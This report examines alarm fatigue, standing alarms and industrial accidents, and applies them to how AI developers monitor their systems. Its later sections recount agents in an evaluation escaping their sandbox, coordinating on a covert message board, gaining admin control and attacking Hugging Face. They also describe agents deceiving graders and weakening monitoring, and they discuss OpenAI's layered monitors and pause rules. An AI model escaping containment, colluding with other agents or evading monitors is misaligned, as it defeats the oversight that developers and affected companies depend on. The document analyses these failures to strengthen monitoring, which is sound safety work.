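| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

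In a statistical model fitted to these data, the typical response time roughly tripled from the lowest group to the highest in intensive care, and doubled on the ward. In the raw ward data, after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, staff still answered half of new alarms within about eight minutes, but one in ten went unanswered for more than an hour. The harm on the ward therefore came mostly from a minority of very late responses, which an average would partly hide.

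A nurse with a heavy workload may have both more alarms and less time to answer them. The researchers had too small a sample to adjust for this, and they describe the work as exploratory. The highest groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The nurses also knew about the cameras, although only four said this made them respond faster.

A larger study at the same hospital, with Bonafide again as first author, weakens the case for alarm fatigue. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients, which was enough to analyze several factors together. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses responded faster when they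 had only one patient, when they had already answered an alarm from that patient, and when no family member was in the room, and they responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms. They took seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable.

That last figure suggests that the nurses could often tell which alarms mattered, so a slow average response may reflect good judgment about the others. The figure is probably based on few cases, since only 1% of ward alarms in the earlier study were actionable. Some of the findings also fit a milder version of alarm fatigue. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues, and everyone slowed a little with each hour of the shift. Experienced nurses may have learned over years to discount alarms, and a count of alarms in the previous two hours would not detect that.

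Direct observation supports this. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports about one response for every three recorded alarms, and only 7% of the responses included an intervention. Nurses decided whether to respond partly by what they knew about the patient and partly by how long the alarm lasted. Duration is useful on a ward because a moving child can set off a brief alarm. It is much less useful to an AI team because harmless updates also cause long alarms.

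Many other studies of alarm fatigue use questionnaires. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that silencing alarms and trusting them less predicted higher fatigue scores, and *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care* examined fatigue alongside care that nurses left undone. Both surveyed nurses only once, so they can't show whether fatigue leads nurses to silence alarms or the other way around. Fatigue scores are also a poor substitute for measured response times.

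### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers get an automated conflict alert when two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. But at the facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

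This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. The study compared only five facilities. If controllers at all five had come to discount the alerts equally, the study would have found no difference between facilities.

Other figures from air traffic control show that a missing response is hard to interpret. In the US report *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers made no response to most of the alerts, but many alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so an ignored alert would tend to count as a nuisance, and the figures can't show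 whether controllers ignore alerts that matter. The same problem arises if an AI team calculates its monitor's false-alarm rate from the share of pages that engineers closed without action.

### Why the results differ

The share of false alerts doesn't explain the difference between the students and the controllers, because it was similar for both. In the experiment, 44% of the alerts in the group with false alarms were false, compared with 47% in air traffic control.

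A better explanation is how easily people could see the situation for themselves. Controllers watch the radar display as their main task, so they have often already seen what triggers an alert. The students had to judge whether each alert was true from a gauge that was hard to read, while also doing a second task. In the 2015 hospital study, a nurse outside the room got a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", and had to walk to the room to learn more. When checking is slow and alarms all look alike, people can only judge an alarm by how reliable earlier ones were.

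Experience with the particular case also matters. Controllers and nurses know which aircraft or patient they are dealing with, while the students saw a gauge with new limits every 30 seconds. That knowledge may be why the nurses in the larger hospital study reached the important alarms quickly even though most alarms were useless.

An engineer paged about a flag rate above its limit is more like the nurse in the corridor than the controller. Checking would take much less effort if the page also included a few sample conversations and the details that the re-alert procedure records. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies changed the content of the message and measured the effect.

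Comparable measurements of people who review alerts about AI systems are hard to find. An engineer who ignores a page may also risk less than a nurse or a controller, whose mistake could kill someone within minutes.

### Reducing alarms or improving responses

Hospitals can try to change the alarms or the way staff respond to them. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a manual for intensive care nurses. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing or ignoring the alarm without investigating counted as ineffective. Effective responses rose from 38.9% before the manual to 46.9% afterwards, so more than half were still ineffective. A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes of the improvement, and these figures don't measure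 whether patients were better off.

The other approach is to remove alarms that staff never need. In the ward data from Bonafide and colleagues, 510 of the 1,431 alarms about patients' conditions were for heart rate or minor irregular rhythms, and none of the 510 was actionable. Turning them off would have cut alarms by 36% without losing an actionable one in that sample. But it is hard to prove that this would be safe, because zero in 510 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or one in 170, and the average for all ward alarms was only 1%. The uncertainty is even larger because the alarms came from just 20 patients. In intensive care, about two of the 194 heart-rate alarms were actionable, so the same change there would have removed actionable alarms.

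An AI team that reads 500 flags of one kind and finds no misuse still cannot confidently rule out a true rate of 0.6%. At 500 such flags a day, that rate would mean three real cases a day. The team could move these flags out of the paging system and read a random sample of them to keep gathering evidence.

Fewer alarms would save staff time either way, but whether they would also make people safer depends on which of the two hospital studies is more accurate. Removing nonactionable alarms should help with real emergencies if those alarms slow the response to everything, but there is less room for improvement if nurses already reach actionable alarms in under a minute.

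Staff may also lack the authority to make the change. At the hospital in the 2015 study, the monitors used preset limits for each age group, and nurses needed a doctor's order to alter them. This rule prevents hasty recalibration, but it also keeps the people who hear the alarms most often from fixing them.

### One alarm that stays on

A standing alarm sounds once, so there are no response times to measure after the first acknowledgment. Its effect on people's attention to everything else matters more. An alarm system for aircraft over West Africa gives some idea of the risk. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months and judged 313 false, partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors. That is about one false alert a day and one true alert every five or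 six months.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* suggests that if such alerts sound the same as other warnings, controllers might start to disregard those too. Dixon and colleagues' idea that false alarms damage trust in a whole system would predict the same result. AI teams often send every alert to one chat channel or paging tool, where a standing alarm that repeats every four hours looks and sounds like a new one. Moving the standing alarm to a separate channel with its own owner would be a simple precaution, although none of these studies tested it.

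In the hospital videos, the closest case to a standing alarm was a child in intensive care whose monitor alarmed 1,430 times in five hours, almost five times a minute. Bonafide and colleagues left this patient out of their main analysis. The nurse was at the bedside for 1,378 of the alarms, so someone was watching the child directly when the alarm could no longer signal anything new. An AI team could do the equivalent by having someone read a sample of flagged conversations every day until the alarm clears or a better monitor replaces it.

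Some developers will give the first review of alerts to another AI model. That model won't slow down toward the end of a shift, but it could still learn to dismiss alerts. If developers train it on past decisions by tired staff, it may copy their habits, and if its input includes a long list of earlier alerts marked harmless, it may mark the next one harmless too. Developers could test this by giving the model the same real incident after 0, 30 and 80 dismissed alerts and comparing its verdicts.

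## Accidents that developed behind a standing or disabled alarm

Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough to show what people do when one alarm stays on for hours. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this from instrument records, logbooks and recorded phone calls. The cases below are a refinery explosion, a pipeline rupture and a blowout on an oil rig. In each case people had alarms that could have warned them, but the warnings failed for quite different reasons.

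### The Texas City refinery, 2005

On March 23, 2005, BP was restarting a unit at its Texas City refinery after a month of maintenance. The operators had to put some liquid hydrocarbons into the bottom of a 170-foot distillation tower. A gauge measured the liquid level only within the bottom nine feet. One alarm was set to sound when the gauge read 72%, or 7.6 feet. A second alarm had its own sensor and should have sounded at 7.9 feet.

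The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and was still active when the unit exploded at 1:20 p.m., according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Nobody noticed that the second alarm never sounded. The night operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The written procedure called for 50%, but operators usually filled it well above that because the level tended to drop during startup, and running out of liquid could damage equipment.

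The first alarm was in effect acknowledged, because the operators considered a high level normal. The day operator saw a reading of 97% and resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. He kept the outlet valve closed, partly because of a misunderstanding about where the liquid should go. For about three hours, liquid flowed in and little or none flowed out, while the gauge reading fell.

| Time | Gauge reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
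|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe, and its weight raised the pressure enough to open the relief valves. Flammable liquid then escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited. Everyone who died was in or near work trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

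By 1:04 p.m. the reading was six points above the alarm limit and falling by about six points an hour. If the fall had continued for another hour, the alarm would have cleared with the tower almost full. A re-alert rule triggered by a rising value would not have fired.

The operators could also have detected the problem from the second alarm's silence. The gauge read 99%, far above that alarm's limit, so either the alarm or the gauge was wrong. They could also have estimated the level from the flow. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day. Starting from the 97% reading and using the tower's dimensions, this gives a level of roughly 63 feet by 11:16 a.m. Subtracting the 4,100 barrels a day that a faulty meter showed leaving still gives 52 feet, six times the level the gauge implied. The CSB found that the control display gave inadequate information about the imbalance between inflow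 and outflow.

BP's operators had already reported the gauge as faulty, and a sight glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years. The day before the explosion, technicians began testing the critical alarms, but a supervisor told them to stop because there wasn't enough time, then signed off the tests as complete. An AI team that relies on a second monitor while the first is in alarm should therefore test the second one, for example by sending it a few conversations it should flag.

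### The Marshall pipeline, 2010

In July 2010 an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, three minutes into a planned shutdown. The control room staff did not recognize the rupture for more than 17 hours. They attributed the alarms to column separation, which is fairly common during shutdowns and startups. It occurs when the pressure falls so low that a bubble of vapor forms and oil no longer fills the pipe.

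The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the sequence:

| Time | What the staff saw or heard | How they interpreted it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 5:58 to 6:05 p.m. | Pressure loss at the Marshall pumping station and a severe leak alarm | Column separation caused by the shutdown | Left the line shut down for ten hours, as planned |
| July 26, 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | More leak alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Oil had drained out of that part of the line | Pumped for an hour, then stopped |
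| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | The same signs | Severe column separation that needed more pumping | Pumped for half an hour, then stopped |
| 10:16 a.m. | A large pressure drop in the previous day's records | A computer or instrument fault, since nobody had phoned to report oil | Obtained a manager's approval for a third start |
| 11:17 a.m. | A call from a gas company worker who had found oil in a creek | A rupture | Closed the valves within about a minute |

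The pipeline released 843,444 gallons of oil, and the NTSB estimated that 81% of this, or 683,436 gallons, went into the broken line during the two restarts. Without them, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. Operators usually correct column separation by pumping in more oil, which makes a leak worse.

The shutdown also cleared the alarm without fixing its cause, because the leak detector compared the flow into and out of sections of pipe, and the oil had stopped moving. Two operators told investigators that they stopped worrying about the low pressure when the alarm cleared. An AI team that suspends a feature after an alarm could be falsely reassured in the same way. The number of flags will fall whether the cause was a clumsy model update or a misuse campaign, so the fall doesn't show that the team's explanation was right.

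The day shift then handed over to the night shift. The night operator and one of his shift leaders said nobody had told them about the alarm. According to the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2012), Enbridge did not follow its procedures for a suspected leak before the first restart.

During that restart, the specialist who interpreted leak alarms again blamed column separation. He later called the alarm "false" because the detector was unreliable when there was vapor in the pipe. Once his colleagues accepted this explanation, they had a reason to ignore further leak alarms, which were the main evidence against it. An AI team that decides a classifier is misfiring on a new model's answers can fall into the same circular reasoning and treat every further flag as another misfire. The team needs evidence that does not depend on the classifier, such as a person's reading of the flagged conversations.

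The Enbridge staff had evidence of this kind. Shortly before the first restart ended, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in total. One company procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. The ground near Marshall was also fairly flat, whereas column separation usually occurs at high points. The manager who heard about the pressure drop at 10:16 a.m. could have sent someone to look, but said he didn't think it was necessary.

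Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a ruptured line for more than an hour. The company then required staff to shut down a line if they couldn't explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. At Marshall, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that didn't start the ten minutes until the estimated time for refilling the pipe had passed. One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The expiry time on an acknowledged AI alarm could lose its effect in the same way if engineers can extend it whenever they have a plausible explanation.

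### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. Three months later Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) explains that in this mode a control panel would show a problem but no alarm would sound throughout the rig.

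Williams testified that he had found the setting about a year earlier, roughly nine months before the explosion. His supervisors told him that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion. Unlike shelving, a setting with no time limit can stay in place indefinitely unless someone checks for it, as US pipeline operators must do every month.

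Transocean, which owned the rig, agreed that the setup was deliberate and described it as normal maritime practice (Stabroek News, *Key rig alarm disabled before blast*, 2010). The company added that the rig's hundreds of individual fire and gas alarms were in good condition, had not been bypassed and were monitored from the bridge. This is compatible with much of what Williams said, because a gas detector can warn the bridge while the general alarm stays silent.

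The US Coast Guard and Transocean disagreed about the individual detectors. The Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that a number of them were bypassed or inoperable at the time. Relying on the chief electronics technician, it also said that inhibiting certain detectors was standard practice. Transocean released part of an April 2010 inspection report, which found no inhibited detectors apart from those being serviced, according to a press account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The inspection is evidence against a widespread practice, but someone could have inhibited detectors afterwards. Transocean later sent a 110-page response to the Coast Guard's draft report, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean criticizes USCG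 draft report on Deepwater Horizon* lists the functioning of the alarms among the company's four main objections.

It is also uncertain how much difference the general alarm would have made. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reported that Williams believed it would probably have sounded before the explosion. Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* reported that the crew had to raise the alarm over loudspeakers because the general alarm did not go off automatically. But the people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, and the drilling crew already knew it had a problem with the well. An earlier general alarm might have led some of them to move away from danger. It would more clearly have helped people elsewhere on the rig, but all 115 of the others got off alive.

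The alarms that did sound may have mattered more. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody shut down the engines, which could ignite gas. The detectors were not set to shut them down automatically, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure on when to do it by hand. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engine rooms.

The *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011), by the Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator, concluded that the accident resulted from a loss of control over the well, and gives a failure to react to multiple signs of trouble as one of the reasons. Its summary of causes doesn't include the inhibited alarm. The Marshall Islands was not a neutral party, since the rig was registered there and the Coast Guard had criticized its oversight of the rig, but the report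 is a useful check on the popular account that a silenced alarm caused the disaster.

Inhibiting an automatic safety system can be reasonable. *Critical Alarms*, an article in the shipping publication gCaptain, points out that such a system could shut down a ship's propulsion in a storm or close a watertight door on someone. It defends inhibiting alarms if enough people are on watch to act by hand, and argues that the Deepwater Horizon had too few on the night of the blowout. For an AI team, the equivalent condition is that someone watches the dashboard while paging is off, knows which reading requires action and has the authority to suspend the system.

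### Different failures need different remedies

Repeating the alarm would probably not have prevented any of these accidents. At Marshall, the alarm repeated many times. At Texas City, an operator who responded to a repeated alarm would have seen a gauge showing a safe and falling level. On the Deepwater Horizon, the bridge crew heard the gas alarms but did not know when to shut down the engines.

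The operators at Texas City needed a measurement that did not depend on the faulty gauge. Similarly, the daily sample that people read for an AI monitor should also include conversations the classifier did not flag. Otherwise, if the classifier stops detecting a kind of misuse, the flag count could fall while that misuse grows.

The staff at Marshall had good independent measurements but explained them away. Before the restart, they should have decided which result would make them abandon their explanation, and given someone the authority to stop if they saw it. The operator could have stopped legally and safely at any time, but he and the on-call supervisor both deferred to the alarm specialist. An AI team could similarly defer to the engineer who built the monitor, who probably knows best how it can misfire but may know less about how people misuse the system.

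On the Deepwater Horizon, an expiry time would have re-enabled the general alarm, but the bridge crew would still have needed a rule for what to do about the gas when the alarm sounded. A team that acknowledges a standing alarm should therefore write down the reading at which it will suspend the feature or return to the old model. If the only instruction attached to a re-alert is to investigate, the team will have to make that decision under pressure.

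### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study these cases because they ended in disaster. If operators attribute an alarm to a harmless cause and are right, there is usually no investigation. Accident reports therefore show that a standing alarm can hide a disaster, but not how often it does.

According to the Marshall investigation, Enbridge's control room in 2010 averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift to the specialists who interpreted leak alarms. One specialist estimated that column separation caused three in five of the alarms. At two shifts a day, this comes to about 700 to 1,800 such alarms a year. Even if one of them each year were really a rupture, staff who always blamed column separation would be right more than 99.8% of the time. The NTSB called it "natural" for the staff to assume this cause.

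That percentage is probably too high. It is based on the explanations staff gave, and the Marshall alarm would have been counted as column separation if nobody had found the oil. It also covers all of Enbridge's pipelines, while the line that ruptured had produced only three alarms attributed to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. An AI team would make the same mistake if it dismissed a weapons flag because most flags across the whole service are harmless.

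Checking every alarm can be worthwhile even when almost all are harmless, depending on the cost of a missed accident. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is a rupture, and a prompt check would avoid half of the cleanup cost. Marshall's cleanup had cost about $767 million by late 2011, so a check would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $380,000. The 1991 spill was twice as large, but its reported cleanup cost was only $7.5 million, which would lower the limit to $3,750. The limit differs by a factor of about a hundred depending on which accident is used, and people are more likely to remember the expensive one.

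Texas City also had a history of alarm conditions that did not end in an explosion. Most of the unit's startups involved high liquid levels in the tower, and most of the 19 startups in the previous five years departed from the written procedures. The high-level alarm was therefore probably active during many startups that ended safely, so the operators could not tell from it that this one was different. But some of those earlier startups may have been near misses. In earlier years the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, which the refinery's owners had not investigated.

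In hindsight, every alarm seems to point to a rupture, and the staff's other explanations look foolish. It is fairer to compare their decisions with the rules that already existed and with what people said at the time. By that standard, the first diagnosis at Marshall is easier to excuse than the restarts. At 6:05 p.m. the line was shutting down, which often produces odd readings, and the alarm soon cleared. By 7:20 a.m. the staff had exceeded the ten-minute rule, and most of an hour's oil had failed to arrive. The operator had already said during the first restart that the line was either drained or leaking, and after the second he said it looked like a leak. He said both things before anyone in the control room knew that oil had spilled, so his doubts were not a product of hindsight.

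The Deepwater Horizon findings are harder to test this way because many concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011) complained that many of the Coast Guard's findings rested on what "might have happened". This criticism is fair for the claim that shutting down the engines could have prevented an explosion, which nobody can now check, but it applies less to the finding that nobody shut them down.

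Accident reports can still give AI teams specific failures to test for, such as a broken second monitor or an explanation that no new evidence could overturn. But they are poor evidence that shelving or acknowledging an alarm is usually dangerous. The same is true of reports on AI incidents, including the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. To estimate how often a harmless explanation is wrong, researchers would need to randomly sample the alarms that teams closed as harmless and investigate each as thoroughly as they would an accident.

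## What AI developers' incident reports show

OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 is probably the most detailed published account of how an AI developer handled a series of alerts. It covers the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report dates the alerts OpenAI's staff received before and after the attack and describes what they did about them. A dangerous condition persisted for most of two months while staff explained and closed separate alerts about it. This was not a standing alarm in the strict sense, because staff did not leave any one alarm muted for days.

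### The alerts before and after the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The agents should not have been able to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they did both by misusing Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Agents in training runs had started doing this in May.

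| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and some disallowed internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy use by agents had made Artifactory unavailable | Found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
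| July 7 | No new alert | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 11 to 13 | Nothing yet, while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that it had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 to 20 | An alert about unusual use of access rights linked to Artifactory | Stopped the evaluations and found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face |

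On June 27 the responders correctly traced the alert to an evaluation in which agents practice hacking, whereas the pipeline staff at Marshall were wrong about the cause of their alarms. But the scanning was still unsafe, because the agents had moved from their practice targets to the service that connected them to the rest of the network. An AI team that traces extra flags to a model update can make the same mistake. Even if the update is the source, the flagged activity may still be harmful.

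The June responders also knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board in early July or recognize the importance of the agents' communication. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach them. A written record of the cause and the evidence, like the one in the re-alert procedure, would have let whoever handled the July 5 alert see that agents had been sharing information for at least eight days.

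The July fixes worked for a short time. On July 6, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed. But agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and they had a new message board that afternoon. The cyber evaluations had been off for part of those two days, so a quiet service was weak evidence that the fixes were sufficient.

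The delay also affected the models. The research model responsible for most of the attack had been in training while the first message board was open. OpenAI found that training had reinforced unauthorized communication between agents, and it thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them during the evaluation. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages and about 700 took part in the attack.

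The full response did not begin until six days after the Hugging Face breach had ended, when an alert flagged a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders connected the two only on July 20, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn about the breach.

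OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". ITPro presents this as an admission that OpenAI should have noticed sooner, which is a stronger claim, because OpenAI's wording leaves open whether staff acted reasonably on what they knew. OpenAI doesn't mention a rule in force on June 27 that required staff to stop the run, so readers can't compare the decision with the company's procedures, as investigators could at Marshall. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

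### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that raises a highest-priority alert when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams. Under a rule announced on August 18, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

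When someone acknowledges an alarm and lets the activity continue, the default is the opposite. The activity stops only if somebody finds enough evidence of harm, so it continues after an inconclusive investigation just as it would after a reassuring one.

Suppose a developer gets 20 highest-priority alerts in a month, of which one is real. Within 30 minutes the responders can clear 12 of the 19 false alerts, but they can't settle the other seven or the real one. Under OpenAI's rule they pause eight activities, seven of them unnecessarily. If they instead pause only what they can prove harmful, they pause none, and the real incident goes on. The rule is worthwhile if stopping that incident prevents more harm than the eight pauses cause. Better evidence would reduce unnecessary pauses, so the rule also gives a developer a reason to make alerts easier to check.

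OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, had already described another monitor that pauses activity. It watches an internal model that can work on one task for days. OpenAI suspended access to the model after it got around restrictions, and added the monitor before restoring limited access. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would not approve. When it detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm is false.

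| | Acknowledge and continue | Session-pausing monitor | 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the investigation | Activity continues | Activity stops | Activity may continue for 30 minutes |
| Who decides | Whoever is on call | The user | Safety, security and research teams |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | Activity continues | The user chooses | The teams should pause the activity |
| If nobody responds | Activity continues | The session presumably stays paused | Activity continues unless software stops it |

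The session-pausing monitor acts sooner, but it leaves the decision to the researcher, who has the most to gain from continuing. A researcher who has waited two days for a result may be too willing to call the alarm false. The researcher also sees only one session and can't easily tell whether agents elsewhere are doing the same thing. The 30-minute rule brings in people who have less to gain from the result and can see more than one session, but the activity continues while they investigate.

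OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces the activity, so the alert and the investigation could together take an hour. On July 11, the agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining the company's internal data. They then took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one of its machines to having broad administrative access. A pause after an hour would have been too late to stop the first theft but early enough to prevent most of the damage.

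In August, OpenAI was also developing software to end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond quickly. This would close the gap in the table's last row. By late October the system could automatically stop affected work in critical cases, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

The rule might not have changed the decision on June 27. Read strictly, it would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that agents were scanning the network and could hardly have called the alert a false positive. But the rule covers highest-priority alerts from the new monitoring system, and this alert came from a conventional cybersecurity tool. The same alert could still arrive that way, and the 30-minute limit would not apply.

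The severity rating therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's rule is narrower than the version in Fortune (2026), which describes it as covering any alert about concerning activity. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that neither of the two cases OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened its monitoring, received the highest rating. OpenAI's August plan lists behaviors that require escalation, such as unauthorized coordination between agents. This list would at least give on-call staff an instruction for the situation they faced in June.

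The term "false positive" also needs a definition. Like most of the heart-rate alarms in the hospital study, many alerts from a hacking evaluation may be valid but not actionable, because the agent is doing what its developers intended. If responders can clear those alerts as false positives, the rule becomes much weaker, because they can give "it's only an evaluation" as the explanation every time. Otherwise, they will have to pause many ordinary tests.

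Thirty minutes also leaves responders little time to gather evidence beyond the model's own account. They will probably start with the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Fortune notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI found that the models' reasoning was very explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders. A future model may reveal less in its reasoning, so responders could be wrong to clear an alert because the reasoning looks innocent.

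### Four layers of monitors

The monitoring itself has also changed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes them in order:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms, and it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
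2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigative agent reads the full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The early layers use little computing power, which matters because monitoring can require a lot of it. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

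NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that training runs for the most capable models and all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so an incident near its beginning might go unseen for some time. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

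With this design, software dismisses many flags before a person sees them, and other AI models do much of the work of explaining and closing alerts. Any layer that can dismiss false alarms may also dismiss a real incident by mistake. If three layers in a row each pass on 90% of the real incidents they receive, and their mistakes are independent, about 73% reach a person.

The investigative agent can also look up the purpose of an evaluation. This should clear many false alarms, but it could lead the agent to conclude, as people did on June 27, that attacks are normal in a hacking test. Comparing against network logs is a useful protection because it doesn't depend on the monitored agent's reasoning. A logged connection to the outside world is hard to reconcile with a test that should have none.

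### The replay and the September escape

Diario TI reports that the misalignment monitors had not been running on the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. Better thresholds or re-alert rules on those monitors would therefore have made no difference. The alerts in June and July came from other tools, which looked for unusual network use and failing services rather than misbehaving agents. OpenAI's July 20 post shows how much depends on coverage. The company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access to the long-running model, while on the same day its responders were discovering what agents had done in the cyber evaluations.

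OpenAI tested its current monitors by replaying the recorded activity. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the activity before the models could access external services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

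OpenAI probably counted the 30 hours from an escape on the night of July 9. The agents had already regained internet access early on July 8, and if OpenAI had counted from then, the warning would have come about three days before they obtained anything from Hugging Face. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the monitors would have caught the earlier activity, including what staff saw in May and June.

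OpenAI also ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying the incident, so the replay shows that they can detect an attack their designers already knew about. A monitor that failed this test would be plainly inadequate, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack.

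A replay also cannot test how people respond to an alert. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue. A warning 30 hours ahead would have helped only if they had reacted differently to it, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the faster alarm.

OpenAI ran a similar test on the session-pausing monitor before restoring access to the long-running model. It recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. But a model doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior in a replay. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. If OpenAI rated that case as minor because the command failed,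 its ratings are a poor guide to how much harm the next miss could do.

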